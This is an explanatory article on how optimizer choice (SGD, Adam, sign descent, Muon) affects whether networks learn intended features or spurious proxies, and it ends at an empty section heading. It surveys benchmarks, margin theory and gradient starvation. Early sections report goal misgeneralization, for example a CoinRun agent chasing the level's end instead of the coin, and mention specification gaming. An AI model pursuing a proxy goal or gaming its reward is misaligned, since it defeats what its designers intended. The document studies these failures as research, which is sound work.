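# Do optimizers affect whether models learn intended goals or proxies?

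## Intended goals, proxies and what an optimizer can change

A neural network learns from examples, which usually fit more than one rule. A classifier meant to recognize birds can get almost every training photograph right from the scenery alone, and an agent meant to fetch an object can learn to go where the object usually is. The outcome of training depends partly on the optimizer, the procedure that uses gradients to adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights. The gradients show how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. Engineers choose an optimizer mostly for speed and stability. Researchers disagree about whether the choice also affects how likely a network is to learn the intended rule instead of a proxy for it.

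### Two rules that fit the same data

The most common test case is Waterbirds, an image dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The network has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of the birds of each kind appear against the matching background. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) counts 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images. A network that used only the background would therefore label 4,555 of them correctly.

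The remaining 240 images are conflicting examples, on which the background points to the wrong label. A large network can still reach zero training error by following the background and memorizing these exceptions, just as it would under the bird rule. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested this by varying the size of a simple Waterbirds classifier, with extra weight on the rare groups during training. A version too small to fit every training image misclassified 26.6% of the test images in its worst group, while versions large enough to fit them all misclassified at least 42.4%.

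The same ambiguity arises with agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so more levels of that kind could not have distinguished the two goals.

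Both experiments used networks that are small and old by 2026 standards, but the terms developed around them are still in use. The property the designer wants the model to use (the bird, the coin) is the intended feature, or core feature. The background and the end of the level are proxy features, also called spurious features, which predict the label or reward in training but not reliably elsewhere. Shortcut learning means relying on a proxy even though the intended feature was available. Goal misgeneralization is the corresponding failure in an agent, which stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The CoinRun agent is an example because it still cleared the obstacles on its way to the wrong place, whereas falling into the first pit would have been a capability failure.

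A model can learn a proxy even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from specification gaming, where the designer's reward is itself flawed. CoinRun rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. If it had rewarded distance travelled to the right, an agent that skipped the coin would have been doing exactly what earned it reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and trained beside an expert companion. When Shah and colleagues swapped in a companion that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the penalties it collected. A better reward function fixes specification gaming, but in these cases the reward was already right, so the fix has to come from the data or from whatever makes the learner favour one rule over another.

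Shah and colleagues describe that last factor using two settings of a network's weights, θ₁ and θ₂, that both do well in training but behave differently in new situations. The model's inductive biases and chance factors, such as its random starting weights, determine which setting training produces. Langosco and colleagues count the training algorithm among the sources of inductive bias. The optimizer's contribution, called implicit bias, is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

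### The update rules

In the formulas below, W stands for the weights, g for the gradient on the current batch of examples, and η for the learning rate, which scales every step. The arrow means "becomes".

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient on a small random batch:

W ← W − η g

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running sum in which older gradients fade by a factor μ, often 0.9, at each step:

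m ← μ m + g, then W ← W − η m

Sign descent, which papers write as signGD, moves every weight by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradient:

W ← W − η sign(g)

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the typical recent size of that gradient:

W ← W − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m is the running average of the gradient, m ← β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g, and v is the running average of its square, v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g². Both start at zero and would be too small early on, so Adam corrects them at step t: m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ). β₁ (0.9 by default) sets how quickly old gradients fade from the average, β₂ (0.999) does the same for their squares, and ε (10⁻⁸) keeps the result of the division from becoming extremely large when v̂ is close to zero. Optimizers that rescale each weight's step in this way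 are called adaptive methods. The older RMSProp has the current gradient in the numerator instead of a running average, as the formulas in *An overview of gradient descent optimization algorithms* (2016) show.

After one batch, Adam has m = (1 − β₁)g and v = (1 − β₂)g². Bias correction divides out the factors in parentheses, leaving m̂ = g and v̂ = g². The first step is therefore ηg / (|g| + ε), which is approximately η times the sign of g when |g| is much larger than ε. If two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.001, SGD moves the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.000001, while Adam moves both by about 0.001. Adam thus moves a weight tied to a weak signal in the data as far as a weight tied to a strong one, and much of the argument about proxies starts from this difference between Adam and SGD.

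On later steps the fraction stays near plus or minus one for weights whose gradients keep their sign and shrinks towards zero for weights whose gradients keep flipping. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) accordingly splits the update into a direction, which comes from the gradient's sign, and a length, which depends on how noisy the gradient is. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) tested which part matters by randomly shuffling the lengths among the weights, and the altered optimizer performed very much like Adam. This gives some support to theorists who analyse sign descent in place of Adam, as they often do. The two are identical at every step when β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero. However, models trained with optimizers that perform similarly may still learn different features.

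Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced it, and Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give its idealized update. Any matrix breaks down into a set of directions, each with a strength (its singular value). If the momentum matrix m breaks down as U S Vᵀ, with the strengths in S, Muon keeps the directions and sets every strength to one:

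W ← W − η U Vᵀ

Where momentum SGD would move a hundred times further along one direction than along another, Muon moves equally far along both. Computing the exact breakdown at every step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates it with a short iterative procedure. PyTorch's *Muon*, the version in a widely used programming library, runs five rounds of this procedure by default and handles only the two-dimensional weight matrices of hidden layers. For everything else, PyTorch's documentation recommends a standard method such as AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. A language model "trained with Muon" is therefore also trained partly with a method like Adam. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes Muon as increasingly common in training large language models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek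 uses AdamW for the embeddings and the prediction head and Muon for most other parts.

### Measuring which feature a network uses

Average accuracy hides reliance on a proxy because most test images resemble the training images. Researchers therefore split the test set into groups, one for each combination of label and proxy, and report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds using SGD with ordinary settings. The networks classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on the test set, but 60.0% on the worst group.

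Three other benchmarks are often used alongside Waterbirds. In CelebA, the task is to classify whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond, and the proxy is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the proxy is words such as "never" and "nothing", which are disproportionately common in contradictions. The same 2019 experiments gave average and worst-group accuracies of 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and of 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI. In CivilComments, the task is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the proxy is any mention of a demographic group, such as a religion or a gender. *WILDS* (2020) scores its 450,000 comments over 16 groups, while a coarser version records only whether a comment mentions any demographic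 group, so worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable.

Researchers conventionally train image models with SGD and text models with Adam or AdamW, so a difference between results on image and text benchmarks may come from the data, the architecture or the optimizer. Only experiments that change the optimizer on the same benchmark can separate the optimizer's effect from the other two.

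Worst-group accuracy can show that a model fails, but not what it has learned. Removing the proxy at test time can reveal more. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replaced the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey at test time, and worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. It rose from 38.4% to 94% for a network whose training set had no conflicting examples, so both networks could already recognize the birds. Some of that ability may predate the Waterbirds training, because the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. However, Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other data without ImageNet pretraining.

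Another way to test which feature a model uses is to flip the proxy so that it contradicts the intended feature. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that indicated the digit. Their flipped test set pairs each digit with the pixel for a different digit, and they score the answers against both the digit and the pixel. No answer can match both, so the two scores show directly which feature the model follows. Their proxy-removed test uses the digits without the pixel.

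Decoded accuracy is a network's accuracy after its last layer is replaced with one trained on balanced data, where the proxy no longer predicts the label. The other layers stay frozen, so if the new layer classifies well, they must already have represented the intended feature. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1% this way. They also tried group DRO, which trains the network to minimize the worst group's loss. It reached 90.6% with its original last layer and 90% with a new one, so its large advantage over ordinary training came mainly from weighing the features better.

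A network can represent a feature and still fail to use it. This is easiest to see in the last layer, which multiplies each feature it receives by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, with weight 2, and another is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, with weight 3. A waterbird on land then scores 2 − 3 = −1, so the network calls it a landbird. If the background feature were set to zero, the score would be 2, which is correct. Training puts little pressure on these weights to change, because both features point the same way on 95% of the images and the network can memorize the rest. An optimizer could thus influence the outcome through the features that form and through the weight each of them gets.

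The measures can disagree sharply. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a network with SGD on images that show a handwritten 0 or 1 (the proxy) above a photograph of a car or a truck (the intended feature). Worst-group accuracy was 0.81%, but decoded accuracy was 71.04%. Blacking out the digit raised worst-group accuracy only to 1.66%. A likely reason, which Kirichenko and colleagues had warned about, is that a black patch looks more like a 1 than a 0 because a 1 has fewer white pixels. The network may therefore still treat the blacked-out half as evidence.

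Decoded accuracy can also mislead. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy by using features from all layers. A network with low decoded accuracy may therefore still represent the relevant attribute in an earlier layer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that a network can remain susceptible to the proxy after its last layer is retrained, so high decoded accuracy does not prove that the network has stopped relying on the proxy.

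### Five positions

Vasudeva and colleagues hold that gradient descent favours simple features, and therefore shortcuts, while Adam learns a richer set of features and is more resistant to shortcuts. Others hold that adaptive methods rely on proxies more than SGD does. Dragutinović and colleagues argue that the data determine the outcome, so the same optimizer can help or hurt depending on how strong the proxy is relative to the intended feature. Other researchers consider the learning rate and batch size as important as the optimizer. For agents in particular, some argue that the variety of training environments, the history of the training run and chance determine which goal an agent acquires, and that the optimizer plays at most a minor part.

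## How an update rule selects among solutions that fit equally well

Two optimizers can fit the same data perfectly and still produce models that rely on different features. A simple example is a linear model, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose its weights w start at zero and it trains on a single input x, for which the output should be 1. If x has two or more nonzero coordinates, infinitely many settings of the weights give exactly that output. The loss, ½(w·x − 1)², is zero for all of them, so the path the optimizer takes determines which one training reaches.

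### A worked example

The gradient for weight i is (w·x − 1)xᵢ. Gradient descent therefore moves each weight in proportion to its coordinate at every step, and the final weights are a multiple of x. If the output is to be 1, that multiple has to be one over the sum of squares, and coordinate i contributes wᵢxᵢ to the output:

share under gradient descent = xᵢ² / Σⱼ xⱼ²

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction of its coordinate's sign. With steps small enough that the last one does not overshoot, the final weights all have the same size:

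share under sign descent = |xᵢ| / Σⱼ |xⱼ|

Squaring magnifies the advantage of large coordinates. Suppose the intended feature occupies 16 coordinates of size 0.5, like a bird's shape that many weak cues indicate together, and the proxy occupies one coordinate of size 3. Under gradient descent, the squares add up to 4 for the intended feature and 9 for the proxy, so the proxy supplies 9/13 of the output (69%). Under sign descent, the absolute values add up to 8 and 3, so the proxy supplies 3/11 (27%). If the proxy has the opposite sign at test time, the output becomes 4/13 − 9/13 = −0.38 under gradient descent, which is the wrong class, and 8/11 − 3/11 = +0.45 under sign descent, which is the right one.

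The same formulas give different winners for other arrangements of the two features:

| Intended feature | Proxy feature | Proxy's share, gradient descent | Output after flip | Proxy's share, sign descent | Output after flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 coordinates of 0.5 | 1 coordinate of 3 | 69% | −0.38 | 27% | +0.45 |
| 1 coordinate of 3 | 16 coordinates of 0.5 | 31% | +0.38 | 73% | −0.45 |
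| 1 coordinate of 2 | 1 coordinate of 3 | 69% | −0.38 | 60% | −0.20 |

If the intended feature and the proxy swap roles, as in the middle row, gradient descent is right and sign descent is wrong. Sign descent tends to favor features spread over many coordinates, and a proxy can be spread out as easily as an intended feature.

The last row shows the result of rotating the input. Sixteen coordinates of 0.5 form a vector of length √(16 × 0.25) = 2, which a rotation can align with a single axis without losing information. Gradient descent gives the same shares as before because a rotation preserves lengths, but sign descent now gives the proxy 60% and fails as well. The bias of sign descent therefore depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. A feature that occupies many pixels in an image may occupy one neuron in a hidden layer, and sign descent's bias differs between the two cases.

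Muon equalizes updates across singular directions rather than coordinates. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, consider a single example whose input is a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. Gradient descent reaches weights in the ratio 2 to 1, so the stronger direction supplies 80% of the output. Idealized Muon reaches equal weights, so that direction supplies 67%. Muon's preference depends on how a feature is distributed over singular directions. It does not depend on the coordinates in the way sign descent's does, because rotating the matrix's rows or columns does not change its singular values.

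### Largest-margin solutions

Real classifiers train on many examples, usually with a loss that never quite reaches zero. The logistic loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m = y(w·x) and the label y is +1 or −1. If a linear model can separate the two classes, making all the weights larger always lowers the loss further. The weights then grow without limit, but their direction can settle, and the direction alone determines how a linear model without a constant term classifies an input. Theorists describe the direction through its margin:

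margin of w = minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖

The numerator comes from the training example closest to being misclassified. The denominator is a norm, which measures the size of the weights. Dividing by it stops a classifier from increasing its margin just by scaling up its weights. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute weight. With one training example, the direction with the largest L2 margin is the gradient descent solution above, and the one with the largest L∞ margin is the sign descent solution.

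Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on separable data moves the weights towards the direction with the largest L2 margin. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam's L∞ margin converges to the largest possible value. Their proof covers Adam when each step uses the full training set, ε is zero, β₁ is no larger than β₂, and the learning rate shrinks towards zero while its sum over all steps grows without limit.

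The proof compares how fast the largest weight and the numerator of the margin grow during training. Late in training, each Adam step is close to a sign descent step, so the largest weight can grow by little more than the learning rate per step, and its size stays below roughly the sum of all learning rates so far. The numerator grows at least as fast as that sum multiplied by γ, the largest L∞ margin any classifier can achieve, apart from terms that become relatively small. The margin is the numerator divided by the size of the largest weight, so it approaches γ.

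Zhang and colleagues checked this on 50 random points in 50 dimensions with random labels. They drew ten such datasets and kept the one on which the L2 and L∞ solutions differed most. After a million steps, Adam had reached the largest L∞ margin, and gradient descent, with or without momentum, had reached the largest L2 margin. Adam also converges faster in theory. If the learning rate shrinks more slowly than 1/t, where t is the number of steps, Adam's distance from its limit falls as a power of t, whereas the known rate for gradient descent is about log log t / log t.

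Adding weight decay to sign descent limits how large each weight can grow. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step first shrinks a weight w by ηλw and then moves it by η. At size 1/λ, the decay shrinks the weight by as much as the gradient term can add, so it can't grow further. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xie and Li showed in 2024 that if AdamW's weights converge, they satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss under a cap on the size of the largest weight (an L∞ constraint).

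The corresponding norm for Muon is the spectral norm, a matrix's largest singular value. Wu and colleagues credit Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025) with proving that idealized Muon tends to the largest spectral-norm margin. With weight decay, Muon solves a constrained problem, as AdamW does. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that Muon's weights then converge to points that meet the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss with no singular value above 1/λ.

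### Why a largest-margin solution can include the proxy

These theorems do not explain shortcut learning on their own. If the worked example also included a conflicting data point, with the same intended feature but the proxy at −3, any weight on the proxy would raise one point's margin and lower the other's. The largest-margin direction would therefore give the proxy zero weight under either the L2 or the L∞ norm. By this reasoning, the 240 conflicting images in Waterbirds should have been more than enough to stop models from relying on the background, whatever the optimizer.

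The simplest dataset in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) has only four distinct points, one for each combination of an intended feature at ±1 and a proxy at ±B. The largest-L2-margin classifier on these points ignores the proxy, however strongly it correlates with the label. In real images, by contrast, the intended feature varies from one example to the next. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that a classifier needs a larger L2 norm to separate more examples with a margin of 1. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases.

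This gives the proxy a use even when the intended feature is sufficient. A classifier can separate all the examples with the intended feature, which requires a large norm, ‖w_all‖. Alternatively, it can put some weight on the proxy to handle the majority, where the proxy agrees with the label, and use the intended feature mainly for the few conflicting examples, which on their own require only a small norm, ‖w_min‖. When the conflicting examples are rare enough, the combination has the smaller total norm and therefore the larger margin. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms geometric skew. For a proxy with values ±1 and r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖, they bound the proxy's weight in the largest-margin classifier:

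1 − 2√r ≤ w_proxy ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.01, the proxy's weight is at least 0.8. Flipping the proxy then lowers an example's score by at least 1.6, so an example with a margin of 1 drops to −0.6 or below and is misclassified. As the correlation weakens and r approaches 1, the upper bound falls to zero and the classifier stops using the proxy. The lower bound reaches zero earlier, at r = 0.25, so the theorem guarantees reliance on the proxy only when the skew is large enough to put r below 0.25.

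Geometric skew concerns the limit of training. Nagarajan and colleagues also describe a statistical skew, which affects gradient descent that stops at a finite time. On the four-point dataset the largest-margin classifier ignores the proxy, but gradient descent takes extremely long to get there. Take B = 1, a proxy that matches the label on a share p of the examples, and the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, which behaves much like the logistic loss here. The weight b on the proxy stops growing when the matching and conflicting examples pull equally hard:

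p e⁻ᵇ = (1 − p) eᵇ, so b = ½ ln(p / (1 − p))

For p = 0.95 this gives b = 1.47. The proxy's weight never returns to zero, and its influence fades only because the intended feature's weight keeps growing, roughly as ln(0.44 t), where t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The ratio of the proxy's weight to the intended feature's weight falls to 10% when t reaches about 5.7 million, and reaching 5% requires a t about 2.5 million times larger. Under sign descent with small steps, the proxy's weight also settles at about 1.47, but the intended feature's weight grows by the full learning rate at every step, so the ratio reaches 10% at t = 14.7. In this idealized case, the two optimizers have the same limit, and the practical difference is how quickly they approach it.

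To isolate the effect of statistical skew on networks, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which every image appears once with a proxy that matches its label and once with a proxy that contradicts it. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they do not change the largest-margin solution. But networks trained with SGD on the unbalanced dataset relied more on the proxy than networks trained on the balanced one, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

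In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same failure in a model with fewer weights than training examples. Their data have 300 coordinates: a proxy of size 10 that matches the label 90% of the time, an intended feature of size 1 that always matches it, and 298 coordinates of noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. It was then tested on data where the proxy matched the label only 10% of the time. Its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training set, while a model that used only the intended feature would have scored 100%.

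The shortcut needs only a small weight because the proxy is large. A weight of 0.1 on the proxy gives a margin of 1, while the intended feature would need a weight of 1. Relying on the proxy misclassifies the conflicting examples, which the model corrects by memorizing their noise. Suppose the weight on each noise coordinate is the sum, over the conflicting examples, of the coordinate's value times the example's label. The margins of those examples then rise in proportion to the number of noise coordinates d, while the margins of the other examples shift up or down only by an amount of order √d. With enough noise coordinates, the model can therefore correct the conflicting examples with little effect on the others. Puli and colleagues proved that when the conflicting examples make up less than a tenth of the data, and both d and the size of the proxy are large enough, the proxy contributes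 more to the output of the largest-L2-margin classifier than the intended feature does. New conflicting examples have new noise, so the memorized weights do not help, and accuracy on them is at most 50%.

Geometric skew and the theorem on memorized noise both concern the L2 margin, and neither automatically carries over to Adam's L∞ margin. A rough calculation suggests that the L∞ norm could make memorization worse. Weights with an L2 norm of 1 can use the 298 noise coordinates to add about 17 (√298) to the margin of a single example. Weights with an L∞ norm of 1 can add about 238, since every weight can be as large as 1 and the noise has an average absolute value of 0.8. The intended coordinate adds 1 in both cases. Sign descent's preference for spread-out features, which helped it in the first row of the table, also applies to noise, the most spread-out signal in these data.

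### Changing the loss instead of the optimizer

The largest-margin bias comes from the loss as well as from the update rule. The logistic loss rewards ever-larger margins and tolerates large differences between them, so the proxy can give the majority comfortable margins while memorized noise just gets the exceptions over the line. Puli and colleagues therefore turned to losses that favour the same margin on every example. The simplest is spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had derived from different principles in 2021. It adds a penalty on the square of the model's output f:

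log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + λf²

For λ = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 and rises beyond it. The loss discourages relying on the proxy, because doing so raises the margins of examples where the proxy matches the label and lowers the margins of examples where it conflicts. In the linear task with more examples than coordinates, they proved that a classifier with exactly equal margins uses only the intended feature, because no combination of the proxy and the noise gives a constant margin across that many examples.

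They tested four such losses on standard benchmarks, using Adam throughout and two random seeds per setting. With tuning on validation data that had group labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.8% with the ordinary loss to 75.9–80.5% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 79.4–82.8% on CelebA, and from 60.1% to 67.8–69.9% on CivilComments. Without group labels, the ordinary loss reached only 57.5% on CelebA, against 70.3% or more for the equal-margin losses. Because there were only two seeds, the consistency of the gains across losses and datasets is better evidence than any single gain. The CelebA gain with group labels is less certain than the other two, since the ordinary loss had a standard deviation of 9.4 points across seeds there.

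These experiments hold the optimizer constant, so they cannot rank optimizers, but they do show that Adam's update rule alone does not determine the amount of shortcut learning. The choice of optimizer may still matter under the equal-margin losses. A network with more weights than examples can usually achieve equal margins in many ways, as Puli and colleagues acknowledge, so something else has to determine which one the network learns. The worked example has a single training pattern, so every solution has equal margins on all the data, yet the two optimizers led to different features.

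### The distance between the limit and actual training

The solution Adam converges to depends on ε, the small constant in the denominator of its step, η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε). As training continues on separable data, the gradients shrink towards zero. Once √v̂ is far below ε, the denominator is practically constant and the step becomes η m̂ / ε, which is gradient descent with momentum and a very large learning rate. Zhang and colleagues report that Wang and co-workers used this to prove that Adam with a positive ε ends at the same L2 solution as gradient descent. Their 2021 paper covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant, and a 2022 paper covers linear models.

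Two opposite theorems about the same optimizer can both be true, because one sets ε to zero and the other applies only once everything else is smaller than ε. In practice, it matters which theorem describes a training run of ordinary length. In a million-step experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Adam with the default ε of 10⁻⁸ behaved like Adam with ε set to zero and stayed at the L∞ solution.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long the change takes. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, Adam's updates start to resemble those of gradient descent after a number of steps that grows only with the square of log(1/ε), so lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ delays this only about fourfold. At that point, the classifier is still close to the largest L∞ margin. Its weights have grown to a size of order log(1/ε), and they must move a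 comparable distance to change direction. But the gradients are by then so small that the distance covered grows only with the logarithm of the summed learning rates. Reaching a given L2 margin larger than that of every L∞ solution therefore takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, or exponentially in a power of 1/ε if the learning rate falls as 1/t.

Fan and Szepesvári confirmed the delay on eight synthetic datasets. With ε at 10⁻¹¹, they measured the classifier when Adam's step differed from a scaled gradient step by only about 6%. The classifier still fell short of the largest L2 margin by 83% as much as the best L∞ solution does. For linear models trained on the full dataset, this favours the L∞ result as a description of Adam in practice. ε may affect deeper models earlier. In *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026) studied a simplified version of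 Adam for deep linear networks. They found that a positive ε brings back slow, gradient-descent-like learning wherever gradients are small, which can happen long before training converges.

Batch size is a more serious complication, because Adam almost never trains on the full dataset at each step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) presents constructed datasets on which Adam, without ε and with one example per step, converges to the solution with the largest L2 margin. In this setting v̂ averages the squares of very different gradients, so dividing by √v̂ no longer reduces each step to a sign. On general data, the paper's approximation for β₂ close to 1 maximizes a margin in a norm that depends on the data. Signum, which takes the sign of the momentum, keeps the L∞ bias at every batch size. A theorem about sign descent is therefore more reliable evidence about Signum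 than about Adam with small batches.

Muon's common implementation also differs from its idealized rule. It divides the momentum matrix by its L2 (Frobenius) norm plus an ε of 10⁻⁷, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards one. When the gradient is far smaller than ε, the singular values entering the polynomial are tiny. Near zero the polynomial multiplies by 3.4445, so five rounds multiply every singular value by about 485 and leave their ratios unchanged, which makes the step an ordinary gradient step. Wu and colleagues proved in October 2026 that with a fixed number of rounds and a positive ε, Muon converges to the largest L2 margin and loses its spectral bias.

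Their theorem, like the one on Adam's ε, describes very long training. For the logistic loss it also assumes a very small learning rate, below one billionth with the default ε and inputs of unit norm. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the same behaviour may occur at larger rates. Before ε dominates, the polynomial can make practical Muon favour weak directions even more than the theory of idealized Muon predicts. On the example with 2 and 1 on the diagonal, five rounds of the polynomial without ε give the stronger direction between 5/9 and 3/4 of the weaker direction's weight. The stronger direction's share of the output is then between 53% and 60%, compared with 67% for idealized Muon and 80% for gradient descent.

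For nonlinear networks, the existing margin results are weaker. They cover homogeneous networks and show convergence to points that satisfy first-order conditions for a large margin, and a network can have many such points. Vasudeva and colleagues object that these results do not connect the margin to the type of features a network learns or to the complexity of its decision boundary, so their own theorems on two-layer networks follow the neurons directly. The objection applies even to the linear case. With the same optimizer and norm, the classifier with the largest L∞ margin relied mainly on the intended feature in one row of the table and mainly on the proxy in the next. Predicting the outcome requires knowing how large each feature is and how many coordinates it occupies. In a deep network, the coordinates of every layer after the first are neurons that form during training, so the optimizer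 also influences the representation that its bias acts on.

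## The case that gradient descent favours shortcuts and Adam resists them

The evidence that gradient descent favours simple features is older and stronger than the evidence that Adam resists shortcuts by also learning complex features.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly, but some features need a more complicated decision boundary than others. (A different Shah wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*.) In one dataset, each example consists of 50 numbers. The simple one lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative examples, so a single cut separates the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

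To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the network's scores no longer distinguished the classes. When they shuffled all 49 banded features at once, the scores stayed essentially the same. Networks trained without the simple feature used the banded features to reach 100% accuracy, so the banded features were learnable.

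This tendency to learn simple features first, sometimes to the exclusion of others, is called simplicity bias, and it can lower accuracy even on ordinary test data. In another experiment, a network could reach only 95% accuracy using the simple feature, which was noisy, but 100% using features with seven bands. Even with the best of 180 combinations of SGD's learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, the networks relied on the noisy feature and scored about 95%.

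The same paper introduced the stacked images of digits and vehicles that Vasudeva and colleagues later used. Originally, the digit and the vehicle always agreed with the label. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles. Harshay Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. With d input coordinates, gradient descent gives the simple coordinate a weight roughly √d times larger than the weight of a three-band coordinate. The three-band coordinate's weight hardly moves from its random starting value.

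However, their results count against the claim that Adam resists shortcuts. They trained networks on two of the synthetic datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, using four activation functions. After they shuffled the simplest feature, every combination scored between 0.495 and 0.502 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, so Adam and RMSProp relied on that feature as completely as SGD did.

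### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias may arise because learning one feature removes the gradient needed to learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the case where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength.

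The effect comes from the logistic loss, which scales each example's gradient by 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the example's margin. This factor falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once a network has learned one feature well enough to give most examples a margin of 4, those examples contribute less than 4% of their original gradient, so little gradient remains for learning their other features.

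Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated this with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network relied almost entirely on horizontal position, and its boundary ran very close to the points. They also proved, for a linearized network with two overlapping features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

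LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, give a more recent proof that does not need the linear approximation. They study a two-layer network trained with SGD on labels that depend on whether two inputs differ (the XOR function). A third input, the proxy, matches the label on most examples. The weight on the proxy grows exponentially fast, producing large margins that slow all further learning while the XOR feature is still weak. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the proxy is right and to 0% on examples where it is wrong, even with enough data to learn XOR if the proxy were absent.

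The theorem assumes that conflicting examples become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when these examples make up a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns XOR but does not forget the proxy. For ordinary datasets, this supports the weaker claim that SGD learns the shortcut first and keeps it.

When Pezeshki and colleagues switched to Adam on the crescents, the boundary did not become curved, even though Adam keeps taking large steps as gradients shrink and so might be expected to counteract starvation. If Adam does resist shortcuts, the reason has to be more specific than these large steps.

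### Three clusters and a bent boundary

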